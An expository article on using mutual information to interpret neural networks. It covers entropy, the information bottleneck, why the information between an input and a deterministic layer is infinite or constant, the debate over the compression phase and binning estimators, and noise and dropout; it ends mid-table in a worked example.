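# Mutual Information as a Tool for Interpreting Neural Networks: Why It Is Hard to Compute and Hard to Read

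## What mutual information measures and why it is applied to neural networks

In information theory, mutual information measures how much learning the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another, usually in bits. It applies to any two variables that might depend on each other, such as a symptom and a disease, or a transmitted signal and the noisy copy received. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have applied it to artificial neural networks, hoping to measure what each part of a network keeps and discards from its input.

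People specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network will encode the things it distinguishes. Mutual information is an appealing place to start because it doesn't require knowing that encoding, and it uses the same unit for every layer and every network.

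### A network as a chain of representations

A simple feedforward network passes its input X (the pixels of an image, say) through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and applies a nonlinear function to each result:

hₖ = σ(Wₖ hₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

The numbers a layer outputs are its activations. The vector of activations that a layer, or another chosen part of the network, produces for an input is its representation, T. A network with several layers has several representations, T₁, T₂ and so on, and finally outputs a prediction, Ŷ. Y is what the network should predict, or any other property of the input that an investigator cares about, such as whether a sentence is in French.

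The input X is a random variable because inputs are drawn from a probability distribution, and T is one as well because it depends on X. The mutual information between them therefore depends on both the network and the input distribution, so changing the distribution can change its value even if every weight stays the same.

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) used a small network that recurs in this literature. Its inputs are 12 binary digits, giving 4,096 equally likely patterns, each with a yes-or-no label. They treated each whole layer as a single random variable.

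### Entropy, mutual information and a worked example

The unit comes from the engineer and mathematician Claude Shannon, who argued in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) for measuring information by the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Adding one two-position relay to a bank of relays doubles the number of possible states and should add one unit of storage, as it does with a base-2 logarithm. A teletype symbol chosen freely from 32 carries 5 bits, and one of the 4,096 patterns above carries 12.

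When the possibilities are not equally likely, the measure becomes an average, the entropy:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits because its outcome is more predictable. If entropy is calculated with the natural logarithm instead of log₂, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Machine learning papers use both units, so figures from different papers may need converting before they can be compared.

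Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once T is known:

H(Y|T) = −Σ p(y,t) log₂ p(y|t)

Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T)

Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing T reduces uncertainty about Y by the same amount as knowing Y reduces uncertainty about T. It is zero if and only if the two variables are independent, and for discrete variables it cannot exceed the entropy of either one.

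There is a second way to write the same quantity, and many methods of estimating it start from there. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q, as the average under p of the logarithm of their ratio: D(p‖q) = Σ p(z) log₂ [p(z)/q(z)]. Mutual information is the divergence of the true joint distribution from the one that would hold if the variables were independent:

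I(T;Y) = D( p(t,y) ‖ p(t)p(y) )

The logarithm inside this average, log₂ [p(t,y) / (p(t)p(y))], is the pointwise mutual information of one pair of values. It is positive for pairs that occur together more often than they would if the two variables were independent, and negative for pairs that do so less often.

Suppose a property Y is present in half of all inputs, and a binary feature in the network fires on 90% of the inputs that have the property and 10% of those that lack it. Before the feature is observed, the uncertainty about Y is 1 bit. The feature fires on half of all inputs, and the property is present with probability 0.9 when it fires and 0.1 when it doesn't. In both cases the remaining uncertainty is H(0.1) = 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between the feature and Y is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits (0.37 nats).

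The divergence form gives the same figure, pair by pair:

| Case | Actual probability | Probability if independent | Pointwise mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property present, feature fires | 0.45 | 0.25 | +0.85 bits |
| Property present, feature silent | 0.05 | 0.25 | −2.32 bits |
| Property absent, feature fires | 0.05 | 0.25 | −2.32 bits |
| Property absent, feature silent | 0.45 | 0.25 | +0.85 bits |

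Weighting each pointwise value by its actual probability gives 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, which is again 0.53 bits. Guessing from this feature gives the right answer 90% of the time, yet the feature removes only about half of the uncertainty. A feature that allowed 75% correct guesses would carry 0.19 bits.

Activations are usually continuous, and for continuous variables an integral over a probability density replaces the sum in the entropy formula. The result is called differential entropy, h(T) = −∫ p(t) log₂ p(t) dt. Unlike ordinary entropy, it can be negative and depends on the units. For example, an activation spread evenly between 0 and ½ has a differential entropy of −1 bit. Multiplying every activation by 1,000 raises its differential entropy by about 10 bits, although rescaling adds no information. Ellerman (2020), in *Extending Shannon entropy to continuous variables*, quotes Shannon's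 warning that the continuous measurement is "relative to the coordinate system".

Mutual information mostly avoids this problem. Rescaling T shifts both terms of I(T;Y) = h(T) − h(T|Y) by the same amount, so the shift cancels as long as both terms are finite. Differential entropy can be negative, but a negative value for mutual information always means the estimate is wrong.

### Two properties that look like virtues

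Suppose that a second unit further along the network copies the feature from the example but gets it wrong 10% of the time, at random. It now agrees with the property in 82% of cases and carries 0.32 bits about it, down from 0.53. No cleverer second unit could have got above 0.53 by working from the feature alone. This is the data processing inequality. If Z depends on Y only through T (the three then form what probability theorists call a Markov chain, Y → T → Z), then

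I(Z;Y) ≤ I(T;Y)

In the proof, the information that T and Z jointly carry about Y is written in two ways, as I(T;Y) + I(Z;Y|T) and as I(Z;Y) + I(T;Y|Z), where the bar means "given that one already knows". Z adds no information about Y once T is known, so I(Z;Y|T) is zero. Therefore I(T;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(T;Y|Z). The last term cannot be negative, so I(T;Y) is at least as large as I(Z;Y).

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, the paper that brought this analysis to deep networks, applied the inequality layer by layer. Each layer works only from the one before it, so

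I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(Ŷ;Y)

and likewise H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) and so on. If a layer loses information about the label, no later layer can recover it. *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning* (2018) goes a step further and argues that the loss is probably strict at each layer, because the map a layer computes is unlikely to be reversible. (Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer. The chain then holds only if T includes whatever the connections carry.)

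Information about a property of the input cannot increase from one layer to the next, so one should be able to find the layer at which that information disappears. The same limit means that a classifier's layers, however useful, do not add information about the label. The raw pixels of a photograph carry at least as much information about whether it shows a cat as the last layer of the best classifier does.

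The other property is invariance. For any invertible functions φ and ψ,

I(φ(T);ψ(Y)) = I(T;Y)

This follows from the data processing inequality. Neither applying φ nor undoing it can increase the mutual information, so it must stay the same. In the worked example, a feature that fires on 10% of the positives and 90% of the negatives also carries 0.53 bits, because it is the original feature with its two states swapped. Scaling a layer's activations, shuffling its neurons or rotating the activation space does not change the mutual information either.

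Two networks with the same performance can arrange their neurons quite differently. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wanted to count such networks as equivalent, and concluded that interpreting a single neuron is practically meaningless. Many people who now study individual features would disagree.

Mutual information also detects dependence of any form, linear or not. Let X take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let T = X². The correlation between X and T is zero because T rises equally as X moves away from 0 in either direction, but their mutual information is 0.92 bits, the full entropy of T. Neural networks are made of nonlinear functions, so a measure that detects only linear relations would miss much of the dependence between their variables.

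### What researchers want to measure

Researchers have used the quantity to measure several different things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

I(X;T) measures how much information about the input a representation retains, whether or not that information is useful. In the 12-digit network, its maximum is 12 bits, which a layer reaches if it gives each of the 4,096 input patterns a different activation vector.

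I(T;Y) is how much the representation tells about a label or a concept. In the same network the input carries about 0.99 bits about the label, so by the data processing inequality no layer can have more. Y need not be the label that the network learned to predict. An investigator might mark inputs by topic, grammatical number or the truth of a statement, and then ask how many bits a layer has about that. (Many approach the same question with a probe, a separate model that they train to predict Y from T.)

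The two quantities fit together. Since Y influences T only through X,

I(X;T) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y)

Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023) call the terms on the right predictive and superfluous information in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, a review of information theory in self-supervised learning. A layer that keeps all 12 bits in the example has about 1 bit of predictive information and 11 bits of superfluous information. A high I(X;T) therefore does not show that a layer is relevant to the task.

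The remaining use is to measure the mutual information between two parts of a network, I(Tₐ;T_b), where Tₐ and T_b may be layers, groups of neurons or single features. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that each layer should carry as little information as possible about the layer before it while retaining as much as possible about the label. Information shared between features also matters when adding up how much each one carries about a property. Two features that each carry 0.53 bits about a property with an entropy of 1 bit cannot together carry 1.06 bits about it.

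### The information bottleneck

Much of this work goes back to *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999), which predates modern deep learning. Shannon had deliberately left meaning out of his theory, writing that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". Tishby, Pereira and Bialek thought that information theory could describe meaning, or at least relevance. In their example, a transcript of speech has entropy orders of magnitude lower than the sound wave, yet it is a good summary because it preserves the words. The words are a second variable, which determines what in the sound is worth preserving.

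So they looked for a representation T of X that is as short as possible while it keeps information about a chosen Y:

minimise I(X;T) − β I(T;Y), over all ways p(t|x) of assigning representations to inputs

The number β sets how much weight relevance gets relative to brevity. At β = 0, the best representation maps every input to a single point. As β grows, the best representation keeps more detail. The optimal solution groups inputs by what they imply about Y, so two inputs that look nothing alike can share a representation if they lead to the same predictions. When the predictions differ, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is the right measure of how much the grouping loses.

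In the 12-digit network, the label depends only on which of 64 groups a pattern belongs to. A layer that recorded only the group would need at most 6 bits about the input instead of 12, and it would keep all 0.99 bits about the label. Tishby and Zaslavsky suggested that the layers of a good deep network should approach this kind of optimum. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby set out to check this by plotting each layer's I(X;T) against its I(T;Y), a plot they called the information plane.

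It is not obvious that Shannon's mutual information is the right measure of relevance. According to *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), a review of the information bottleneck method and its variants, the choice seems to have been based on intuition rather than on solving a well-posed problem in information theory. Researchers connected the method to source coding, the theory of compressing messages, only later. The objective could still be right, but it remains an open question whether the number of bits is what we want to know about a trained network.

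### Three difficulties

For many of the networks that people use, the true value of I(X;T) is either infinite or the same finite number in layer after layer, so measuring it more accurately would not reveal differences between those layers.

Even when the true value is finite and informative, the estimate may be bad. Tishby and colleagues assumed finite sets and a known joint distribution. Researchers studying a real network have a limited sample of inputs and, often, thousands of continuous activations per layer. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby could list all 4,096 of their patterns. They said they were convinced that their observations were general, but they left estimation for large real-world problems outside the scope of their paper.

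Even a correct value of mutual information may not be enough to answer a researcher's question. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby granted that invariance "comes with a high cost", because for deterministic rules, mutual information alone cannot distinguish a simple rule from a very complicated one. Barez and colleagues raise a related worry about the many probing studies of 2016 to 2019, which catalogued a wide range of information present in activations. They write that what one may legitimately conclude from the presence of this information still needs careful thought.

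## Why the information between an input and a deterministic layer is infinite or constant

Once training is over, most networks contain no randomness between the input and the last layer. The same photograph produces the same activations every time, so a layer's representation is a fixed function of the input, T = f(X). Such a network is deterministic. Knowing X leaves no doubt about T, which means that H(T|X) = 0 when T is discrete, and

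I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = H(T)

The mutual information between the input and a deterministic layer is therefore the entropy of the layer's values. This entropy is normally infinite when the input is continuous, and when the inputs come from a finite list it is normally the entropy of that list, whatever the network has learned.

### A continuous input

A linear neuron that outputs its input unchanged, T = X, has infinite mutual information with that input when X is uniform between 0 and 1. We can see this by binning the activation, which means dividing its range into intervals and recording only which interval it falls in. With 8 equal bins, the record carries 3 bits about the input, and with 16 it carries 4. Each halving of the bin width adds exactly one bit because it splits every bin into two equally likely halves. The true mutual information is the limit as the bin width goes to zero,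 which is infinite because the exact activation gives all of the input's infinitely many binary digits.

Differential entropy also gives an infinite result. In I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X), the first term is 0 for this neuron. If we know X to within ε, then T lies in an interval of width ε, and its differential entropy is log₂ ε, or −10 bits for ε = 1/1,024. Knowing X exactly means letting ε go to zero, so h(T|X) goes to minus infinity and I(X;T) goes to plus infinity.

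Mutual information can be infinite even when a neuron discards much of its input. For example, a neuron might add two independent continuous inputs, T = X₁ + X₂. The sum does not determine both inputs, but it is still continuous, so I(X;T) is infinite, just as it would be if the neuron preserved both.

In real networks, the mutual information I(X;T) between the input X and a layer's output T is normally infinite. In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved that if part of the input's distribution is continuous, I(X;T) is infinite in every layer for all choices of weights except a set with zero volume, such as matrices of zeros. The proof requires an activation function that never goes flat, such as the sigmoid, tanh, or the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and shrinks negative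 ones.

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(0, x), so it is flat for all negative values and the theorem does not cover it. Its information can be finite, but this is hardly more useful. Suppose a continuous input is equally likely to fall in [0, 0.2] or [0.8, 1]. A small ReLU network outputs 0 up to an input of 0.3, rises linearly to 0.4 as the input goes from 0.3 to 0.7, and is flat after that. Its output takes only two values on these inputs, so it carries exactly 1 bit. If the ramp is shifted to start at 0.1, part of the lower interval lies on the slope, where the output varies continuously, and the information becomes infinite. In a ReLU network of any size, some neuron will usually be active over some stretch of a continuous input, which is enough to make the information infinite.

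Information about the label does not have this problem, because I(T;Y) cannot exceed H(Y) even if T is continuous.

### A finite set of inputs

No dataset is actually continuous, since pixels take a limited number of brightness levels and a researcher has only so many images. Geiger (2020), in the review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, still considers the continuous model appropriate for images because there are so many possible images. But one can also treat the dataset as the whole distribution, and then the mutual information is finite.

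A layer that gives each of the 4,096 patterns its own activation vector has the full 12 bits about the input. In general, if P equally likely inputs all get different vectors,

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = log₂ P − 0 = log₂ P

For 10,000 images, the information is 13.3 bits. It drops only when two inputs produce exactly the same vector, and one such collision lowers it very little. If two of the 4,096 patterns share a vector and the rest have distinct vectors, the information falls from 12 bits to 11.9995 bits.

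Collisions are rare because two inputs x and x′ give a first-layer tanh neuron the same value only if its weights satisfy w·(x − x′) = 0. The weights that do so form a flat slice through the space of possible weights, and a slice has no volume. The 4,096 patterns form about 8.4 million pairs, and the slices for all these pairs together still have no volume. More generally, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) state in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that, for strictly increasing activation functions, the map from a finite set of inputs to a layer is one-to-one for all but a zero-volume set of weights. This includes narrow layers, because arbitrarily small differences in activation are enough to keep inputs apart, so even a layer of two neurons has 12 bits of information about the input.

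So every layer has 12 bits of information about the input at every epoch (one pass through the training data), and even before training starts. If T identifies X, then I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), so even a layer with random weights has all 0.99 bits of information about the label.

The two cases differ only in what happens when the bins become very fine. In this table both inputs go through the neuron T = X:

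| Bin width | Input uniform on [0, 1] | 4,096 evenly spaced inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1/16 | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| 1/4,096 | 12 bits | 12 bits |
| 1/65,536 | 16 bits | 12 bits |
| Limit of zero width | infinite | 12 bits |

Amjad and Geiger studied this problem because other researchers had proposed training networks on the information bottleneck objective. They found that for a deterministic network, the objective is either infinite or piecewise constant. In the second case, it changes only when new weights give two inputs the same layer output or separate two that shared one. Gradient descent can't train a network on this objective because it needs a slope to adjust the weights.

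Computers store activations with limited precision, so strictly speaking they bin them, but this makes little difference because single precision allows roughly 2³² values per neuron. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, measured the 12-digit network at full machine precision and found that the mutual information stayed at 12 bits in most layers. It dropped below that only in the last and smallest layers, near the end of training, when some tanh activations had come so close to −1 or 1 that different activations were stored as the same number.

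### Fitting, compression and the information plane

This makes the best-known experiment in the area look strange. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained tanh networks on the 4,096 patterns, using layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. They repeated training from 50 random initialisations, each with its own random selection of training examples. To compute the two mutual informations, they divided each neuron's range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and counted how often each combination of bins occurred. Then they plotted every layer in the information plane.

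The layers moved in a consistent way. During the first few hundred epochs, I(T;Y) rose as the network learned to fit the labels. Over thousands more epochs, I(X;T) fell. They named this second period the compression phase, and believed it largely explained why deep networks do not overfit, that is, learn the peculiarities of their training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones.

They also proposed a mechanism for compression. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each change to the weights from a small random batch of examples. Around epoch 350, the random variation between batches became larger than the average change. They argued that the weights then drifted like particles in a fluid, which erased information the task didn't need. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, compression also removed information about the label, which they interpreted as overfitting.

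Yet the true values in these networks stay at 12 bits and 0.99 bits for every layer throughout training, apart from the limits of numerical precision. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the changes in the plotted values must come from estimation errors. Binning alone explains some of the pattern. A layer of two neurons with 30 bins each has 900 possible bin combinations, so its binned value can't exceed 9.8 bits.

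Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed solving the problem with deterministic rules by adding a little noise and treating a neuron's sigmoidal output as a probability. But they calculated the values they plotted for hidden layers by binning the neurons' outputs, and the networks themselves used neither bins nor noise.

### The ReLU experiments

In a critique first presented at a conference in 2018, Saxe and colleagues used the original code to reproduce the tanh result, then replaced tanh with ReLU and trained again. Because ReLU activations have no upper limit, they set 100 equal bins between the lowest and highest activations during training. In the ReLU layers, binned information about the input only rose, so there was no compression phase, although the network did well on test data.

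They checked whether the small task or the crude estimator had caused the result. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they trained larger networks and used a different estimator, which replaces each activation vector with a small Gaussian cloud. The tanh network compressed, while the ReLU network compressed only in its final layer, which was sigmoidal. With a third estimator, based on distances between neighbouring points, the original task also showed compression for tanh but not for ReLU. Softsign, which levels off at both ends more gently than tanh, showed mild compression, and softplus, a smoothed ReLU, showed none.

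A model with a single hidden neuron explains the pattern. The input X is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron computes tanh(wX), which is sorted into the same 30 bins. Weights usually start small and grow during training. At w = 0.1 the activations fall in a few central bins, and the binned mutual information is about 2.6 bits. At w = 1 they spread almost evenly over all 30 bins, and the value is 4.9 bits, close to the maximum. At w = 10 most inputs push the activation close to −1 or 1, so the two end bins fill up and the value drops to 2.0 bits. At w = 100 it is 1.2 bits, not much more than the 1 bit in a coin flip. The true mutual information is infinite at all of these weights because tanh is invertible, so the rise and fall both come from where the bin edges are.

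With ReLU, half of the inputs map to zero, and the outputs for the other half spread out as the weight grows. If the bin width stays fixed, each doubling of the weight adds about half a bit to the binned mutual information, without limit.

Saxe and colleagues also eliminated compression in most layers of the tanh network by changing only the bins, keeping the architecture and training the same. They spaced the bins evenly in the neuron's net input, the number that goes into the tanh, which puts many narrow bins near −1 and 1. This makes me doubt that binned values alone can support a claim about what a network learns.

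The rest of the theory fared no better in their tests:

- **Random batches.** Full-batch gradient descent computes each step from all the training data and has no randomness. The tanh networks compressed just as strongly with it.
- **The change in the gradients.** The shift from large average steps to mostly random ones also occurred in networks that did not compress.
- **Generalisation.** Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed and still overfitted.

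They did find something that can fairly be called compression in one experiment. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were pure noise, and assumed a fixed amount of noise in the hidden layer to keep the mutual information finite. During training, information about the irrelevant inputs fell while total information about the input rose. The fall happened while the network was learning the task, with no separate compression phase.

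### The answer from Tishby's group, and other estimators

The Tishby group rejected the critique and argued that Saxe and colleagues had estimated the mutual information incorrectly. This doesn't address the main point, because a better estimator should come closer to the true value, which is constant or infinite. Saxe and colleagues stress that the assumption of bins or noise is separate from the method of estimation. In their linear networks, they could compute the information exactly once they had assumed a noise level, and those networks didn't compress either, whether they generalised well or badly.

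Some later studies, collected in Geiger's review, did show compression in ReLU networks. Chelombiev and colleagues placed the bin edges at percentiles of the activations, separately for each layer and epoch. They saw compression in some randomly initialised ReLU networks but not on average. Depending on the initial weights, the binned value could fall and then rise, rise and then fall, only rise, or hardly move. When they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the ReLU networks did compress. Noshad and colleagues used an estimator that combines bins with random hashing and reported compression for both tanh and ReLU networks.

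Two other teams estimated the information with trained neural networks, and both found compression in deep image classifiers. Jónsson and colleagues found it in the deep layers from the first epoch, with little or none in the early layers. Darlow and Storkey found it at the end of training, and it was stronger in the early layers.

I think this is stronger evidence that the measurements capture different quantities than that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby were right, although compression appears not to be limited to tanh. We would need to know what each measurement responds to before using it to argue about compression.

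### What a binned value measures

In a deterministic network, the information between the input and the binned layer is the entropy of the bins, H(Bin(T)). This entropy depends on how many grid cells the data occupy and how evenly the data are spread across them. Geiger illustrates this with 512 inputs in four equally common classes and a layer that gathers each class into a tight cluster. If the cells are bigger than a cluster but smaller than the gaps between clusters, each class occupies one cell and the binned value is 2 bits. If the cells are so small that every input has its own, the value is 9 bits. If the cells are so large that all the inputs fall into one, the value is zero. The network and its true mutual information, 9 bits, are the same in all three cases.

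Goldfeld and colleagues ran this comparison on the 12-digit network. With coarse bins, the binned value rose and fell over training. As the bins shrank, its curves flattened and converged on 12 bits. They then built noise into the network, which makes the true value finite, and estimated that value with a method whose error they could bound. The estimate rose and fell with the binned entropy, and both followed how tightly the activations clustered. They concluded that the earlier experiments had tracked clustering.

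So when the binned estimate falls in an information plane, it is usually because the activations have drawn together into clusters (geometric compression) or have all shrunk towards one point, not because information has been lost. A fixed grid cannot distinguish clustering from shrinking. In a linear network with one hidden neuron, for example, halving the weight into that neuron and doubling the weight out of it leaves every output unchanged. But the activations now span half as many bins, so for a uniform input the binned value drops by one bit.

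A binned value therefore lacks the invariance that made mutual information attractive. It also need not satisfy the data processing inequality, because the next layer is computed from the activations themselves, not from their binned values. Geiger describes a network, studied by Schiemer and Ye, in which a layer of 2 neurons feeds one of 12. The wider layer had the higher binned value throughout training because it had more cells, not because it had recovered information that the narrow layer had lost.

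The binned value is still useful because it takes little compute and can reveal clustering, but it stops tracking clustering when a layer is wide. Goldfeld and colleagues tested a convolutional network (the usual type for images) on 10,000 MNIST digits, with only two bins per neuron, one for negative values and one for positive. The binned value stayed near its maximum of 13.3 bits in every layer and at every epoch. Even with two bins per neuron, a layer of 128 neurons has 2¹²⁸ cells, so nearly every image gets its own. The network did cluster the images, as shown by the distances between pairs of images in the later layers and by the binned entropy of single neurons, most of which fell over training. Layers in current models can have thousands of neurons, so the binned value of a whole layer is likely to reveal almost nothing.

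Estimates of I(T;Y) are better justified because the quantity is finite, but they can also be very inaccurate. In one MNIST study that Geiger cites, the estimate for the last layer was about 1 bit, although the network classified 96.93% of the digits correctly. With ten equally common classes, that accuracy requires at least about 3 bits.

### Geiger's verdict

Geiger reviewed about twenty studies of information planes and how each estimated its values. He concludes that in deterministic networks, the fall in the plotted value during the compression phase cannot be a fall in I(X;T), as it was originally interpreted. For most estimators, geometric compression explains the fall. The compression phase is also less common than the early claims suggested.

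He finds the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for it. For example, convolutional layers appear to keep every input in the dataset distinct at all stages of training, and their networks generalise well. Networks designed to be invertible also perform well, even though they discard no information about the input, so a small I(X;T) can't be necessary for generalisation.

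The claim can be tested fairly only where I(X;T) is finite, and there are few such tests. Raj and colleagues trained networks whose neurons output only −1 or 1, which keeps I(X;T) finite, and saw layers fit and compress at the same time rather than in two phases. Nguyen and Choi used binary neurons that fire at random with a learned probability, which let them calculate both quantities exactly. Neither fell during training, and no compression phase appeared even when they added a term to the objective that rewarded a low I(X;T). Two studies of small networks don't settle much, but they give little support to the original theory.

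Geiger still sees a use for the information plane. It reduces the geometry of a whole layer to two numbers per epoch, which can show what a training method does to clusters in a way that accuracy alone does not. Overfitting also often appears as a rise and then a fall in the estimated I(T;Y) on data that the network did not train on. But readers need to know how the bins were chosen, which is why Geiger warns against comparing planes from different estimators. Fixed bins respond to both shrinking and clustering. Bins that scale with the largest activation at each epoch respond to clustering but not to overall shrinking. Percentile bins are narrow where the data are dense, which makes a fall in the estimate particularly hard to interpret. An estimator that adds noise measures distances relative to the size of the noise. Two planes of the same network can therefore disagree even when both are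 calculated correctly, because they show, in Geiger's words, "different things despite identical axis labelling".

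## Adding noise, and whether lower information means tighter clusters

If a network's activations contain random noise, the input no longer determines them exactly, and the mutual information between the two can become finite. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls adding noise the simplest way to avoid infinite values. However, the result depends on how much noise there is.

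Take a linear neuron T = wX + N, where the input X is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and N is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. Once we know X, only the noise is still uncertain, so h(T|X) = h(N), which is finite instead of minus infinity. T is Gaussian with variance w² + s², so

I(X;T) = ½ log₂[2πe(w² + s²)] − ½ log₂[2πe s²] = ½ log₂(1 + w²/s²)

With w = 1, the neuron carries 3.3 bits about its input when s = 0.1 and 6.6 bits when s = 0.01. Each further tenfold cut in the noise adds 3.3 bits, without limit, much as each halving of the bin width added 1 bit.

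Only the ratio of w to s matters, so raising the weight from 1 to 10 while keeping the noise at 0.1 also gives 6.6 bits. Scaling up the activations therefore changes the value, even though mutual information was supposed to be unaffected by scale.

The same reasoning applies to a whole layer. The entropy of the noise doesn't depend on the weights. As Geiger points out, the network therefore affects the mutual information only through the entropy of the noisy activations, which depends on how much the noise makes the activations for different inputs overlap. So the noise level plays much the same role as the bin width in his example of four clusters.

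### Noise in the network and noise in the measurement

A researcher can train an ordinary network and add noise only when calculating the mutual information. The network never had to work with this noise, so the noise level is as arbitrary as a bin width. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, contrast this with noise that is present at every hidden neuron during training. In that case, the weights adapt to the noise, and the mutual information is a property of the network itself. The data processing inequality also holds, because each layer computes its output from the noisy values of the layer before it.

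Adding noise only for the measurement is especially problematic when activations have no upper limit. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) attributes some of Saxe and colleagues' results to using a fixed noise level for activations that varied hugely in size, and argues that the level has to be adapted to each layer. Adapting it makes layers of different scales easier to compare, but the researcher still has to choose how large the noise should be relative to the activations.

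Goldfeld and colleagues tested whether noise during training changes what a network learns. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST digits and added Gaussian noise to the tanh activations. The networks made these numbers of errors on the validation images, averaged over eight random initialisations:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 51 |
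| 0.2 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 |

At low noise levels, the hidden activations also resembled those of the noiseless network, so a slightly noisy network is a reasonable stand-in for an ordinary one. But accuracy does not determine how much noise to use. Reducing the noise from 0.1 to 0.05 made no real difference to the errors, yet it would add about 1 bit to the mutual information for the linear neuron above.

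Goldfeld and colleagues would ideally have chosen the noise level that gave the best accuracy, but they sometimes used more noise because it makes mutual information easier to estimate. Since most networks in use have no such noise, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy concede that it is unclear how to relate the theory to common practice.

### Dropout

Dropout is a source of noise that many real networks already have. It multiplies activations by random numbers during training to discourage overfitting. The usual binary form multiplies each neuron's output by 1 with some probability and by 0 otherwise.

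Binary dropout does not make the mutual information finite, as Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) proved in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and keeps each with probability 0.8. All 100 stay on about twice in ten billion passes. In those passes the layer is deterministic and its information about a continuous input is infinite, so the average over all passes is infinite too. Not knowing which neurons were on can reduce this average by at most 100 bits, so the mutual information is still infinite.

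Continuous dropout multiplies each activation f(X) by a random number D drawn from a continuous distribution, usually a Gaussian with mean 1. The noise scales with the activation, so making every activation ten times larger doesn't change the mutual information. The mutual information still depends on the variance of D, and in simulations by Adilova, Geiger and Fischer, higher variance gave lower values.

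The risk with multiplicative noise is that it nearly vanishes when an activation is close to zero. For one neuron that is not exactly zero,

h(T|X) = h(D) + E[log₂ |f(X)|]

where E means the average over inputs. The first term is finite for Gaussian noise. The second is minus infinity if activations come extremely close to zero too often, and then the mutual information may be infinite after all. The proof consists of ruling this out. A logarithm goes to minus infinity so slowly that its average can stay finite: if |f(X)| is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of log₂ |f(X)| is only −1.44 bits.

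For ReLU networks, Adilova, Geiger and Fischer use the fact that the network divides its inputs into finitely many regions and is constant or linear on each. Where the network is linear, its output approaches zero at a steady rate, so if the inputs have a bounded density, the outputs cannot concentrate too heavily near zero. Neurons that are exactly zero cause no problem, because the pattern of which neurons are on or off carries at most 1 bit per neuron. The inputs must also lie within a bounded region.

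Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, extended the result to analytic activation functions, which can be described by a power series around every point. Examples include sigmoid, tanh and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. A network f built from these functions can flatten out as it approaches zero, like r² or r³, so the argument about steady rates fails. But by the Łojasiewicz inequality, |f(x)| is at least C·r^q near the zeros of f, where r is the distance to the nearest zero, and C and q are positive constants. Taking the logarithm turns the power q into a factor, q log₂ r, and the average is still finite. If one layer has finite information, so do the layers computed from it, by the data processing inequality.

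These theorems let researchers study mutual information in much larger and more realistic networks. However, engineers usually switch dropout off after training, which makes the network deterministic again. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer left it on for their measurements, so their values describe the network as it trains rather than in normal use.

They found compression in three image classifiers with continuous Gaussian dropout, but binned values for the same networks showed none. They suggest that either the compression was not geometric or they had too few samples for binning to detect it. Another network used a form of dropout with learned noise levels. Smaller versions of it did not compress, and their information rose throughout training to about the level at which the full-size network finished.

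### When points cluster, information can fall

The idea that low information means tight clusters comes largely from work by Goldfeld and colleagues on noisy networks. Their simplest example is a single tanh neuron whose input is −3, −1, 1 or 3. The neuron has to assign one label to the first three values and a different label to 3. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01.

They treat the neuron as a noisy communication channel, and its four activations as the symbols someone sends over it. The mutual information is then roughly the logarithm of the number of symbols a receiver could tell apart. During training the weight w grows from zero, and the bias settles at about −2.3w, which puts the boundary between the labels at an input of 2.3. If all four inputs are equally likely, the activations and the mutual information at a few weights are:

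| Weight | Input −3 | Input −1 | Input 1 | Input 3 | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.3 | −0.92 | −0.76 | −0.37 | 0.21 | 2.0 bits |
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.86 | 0.60 | 1.5 bits |
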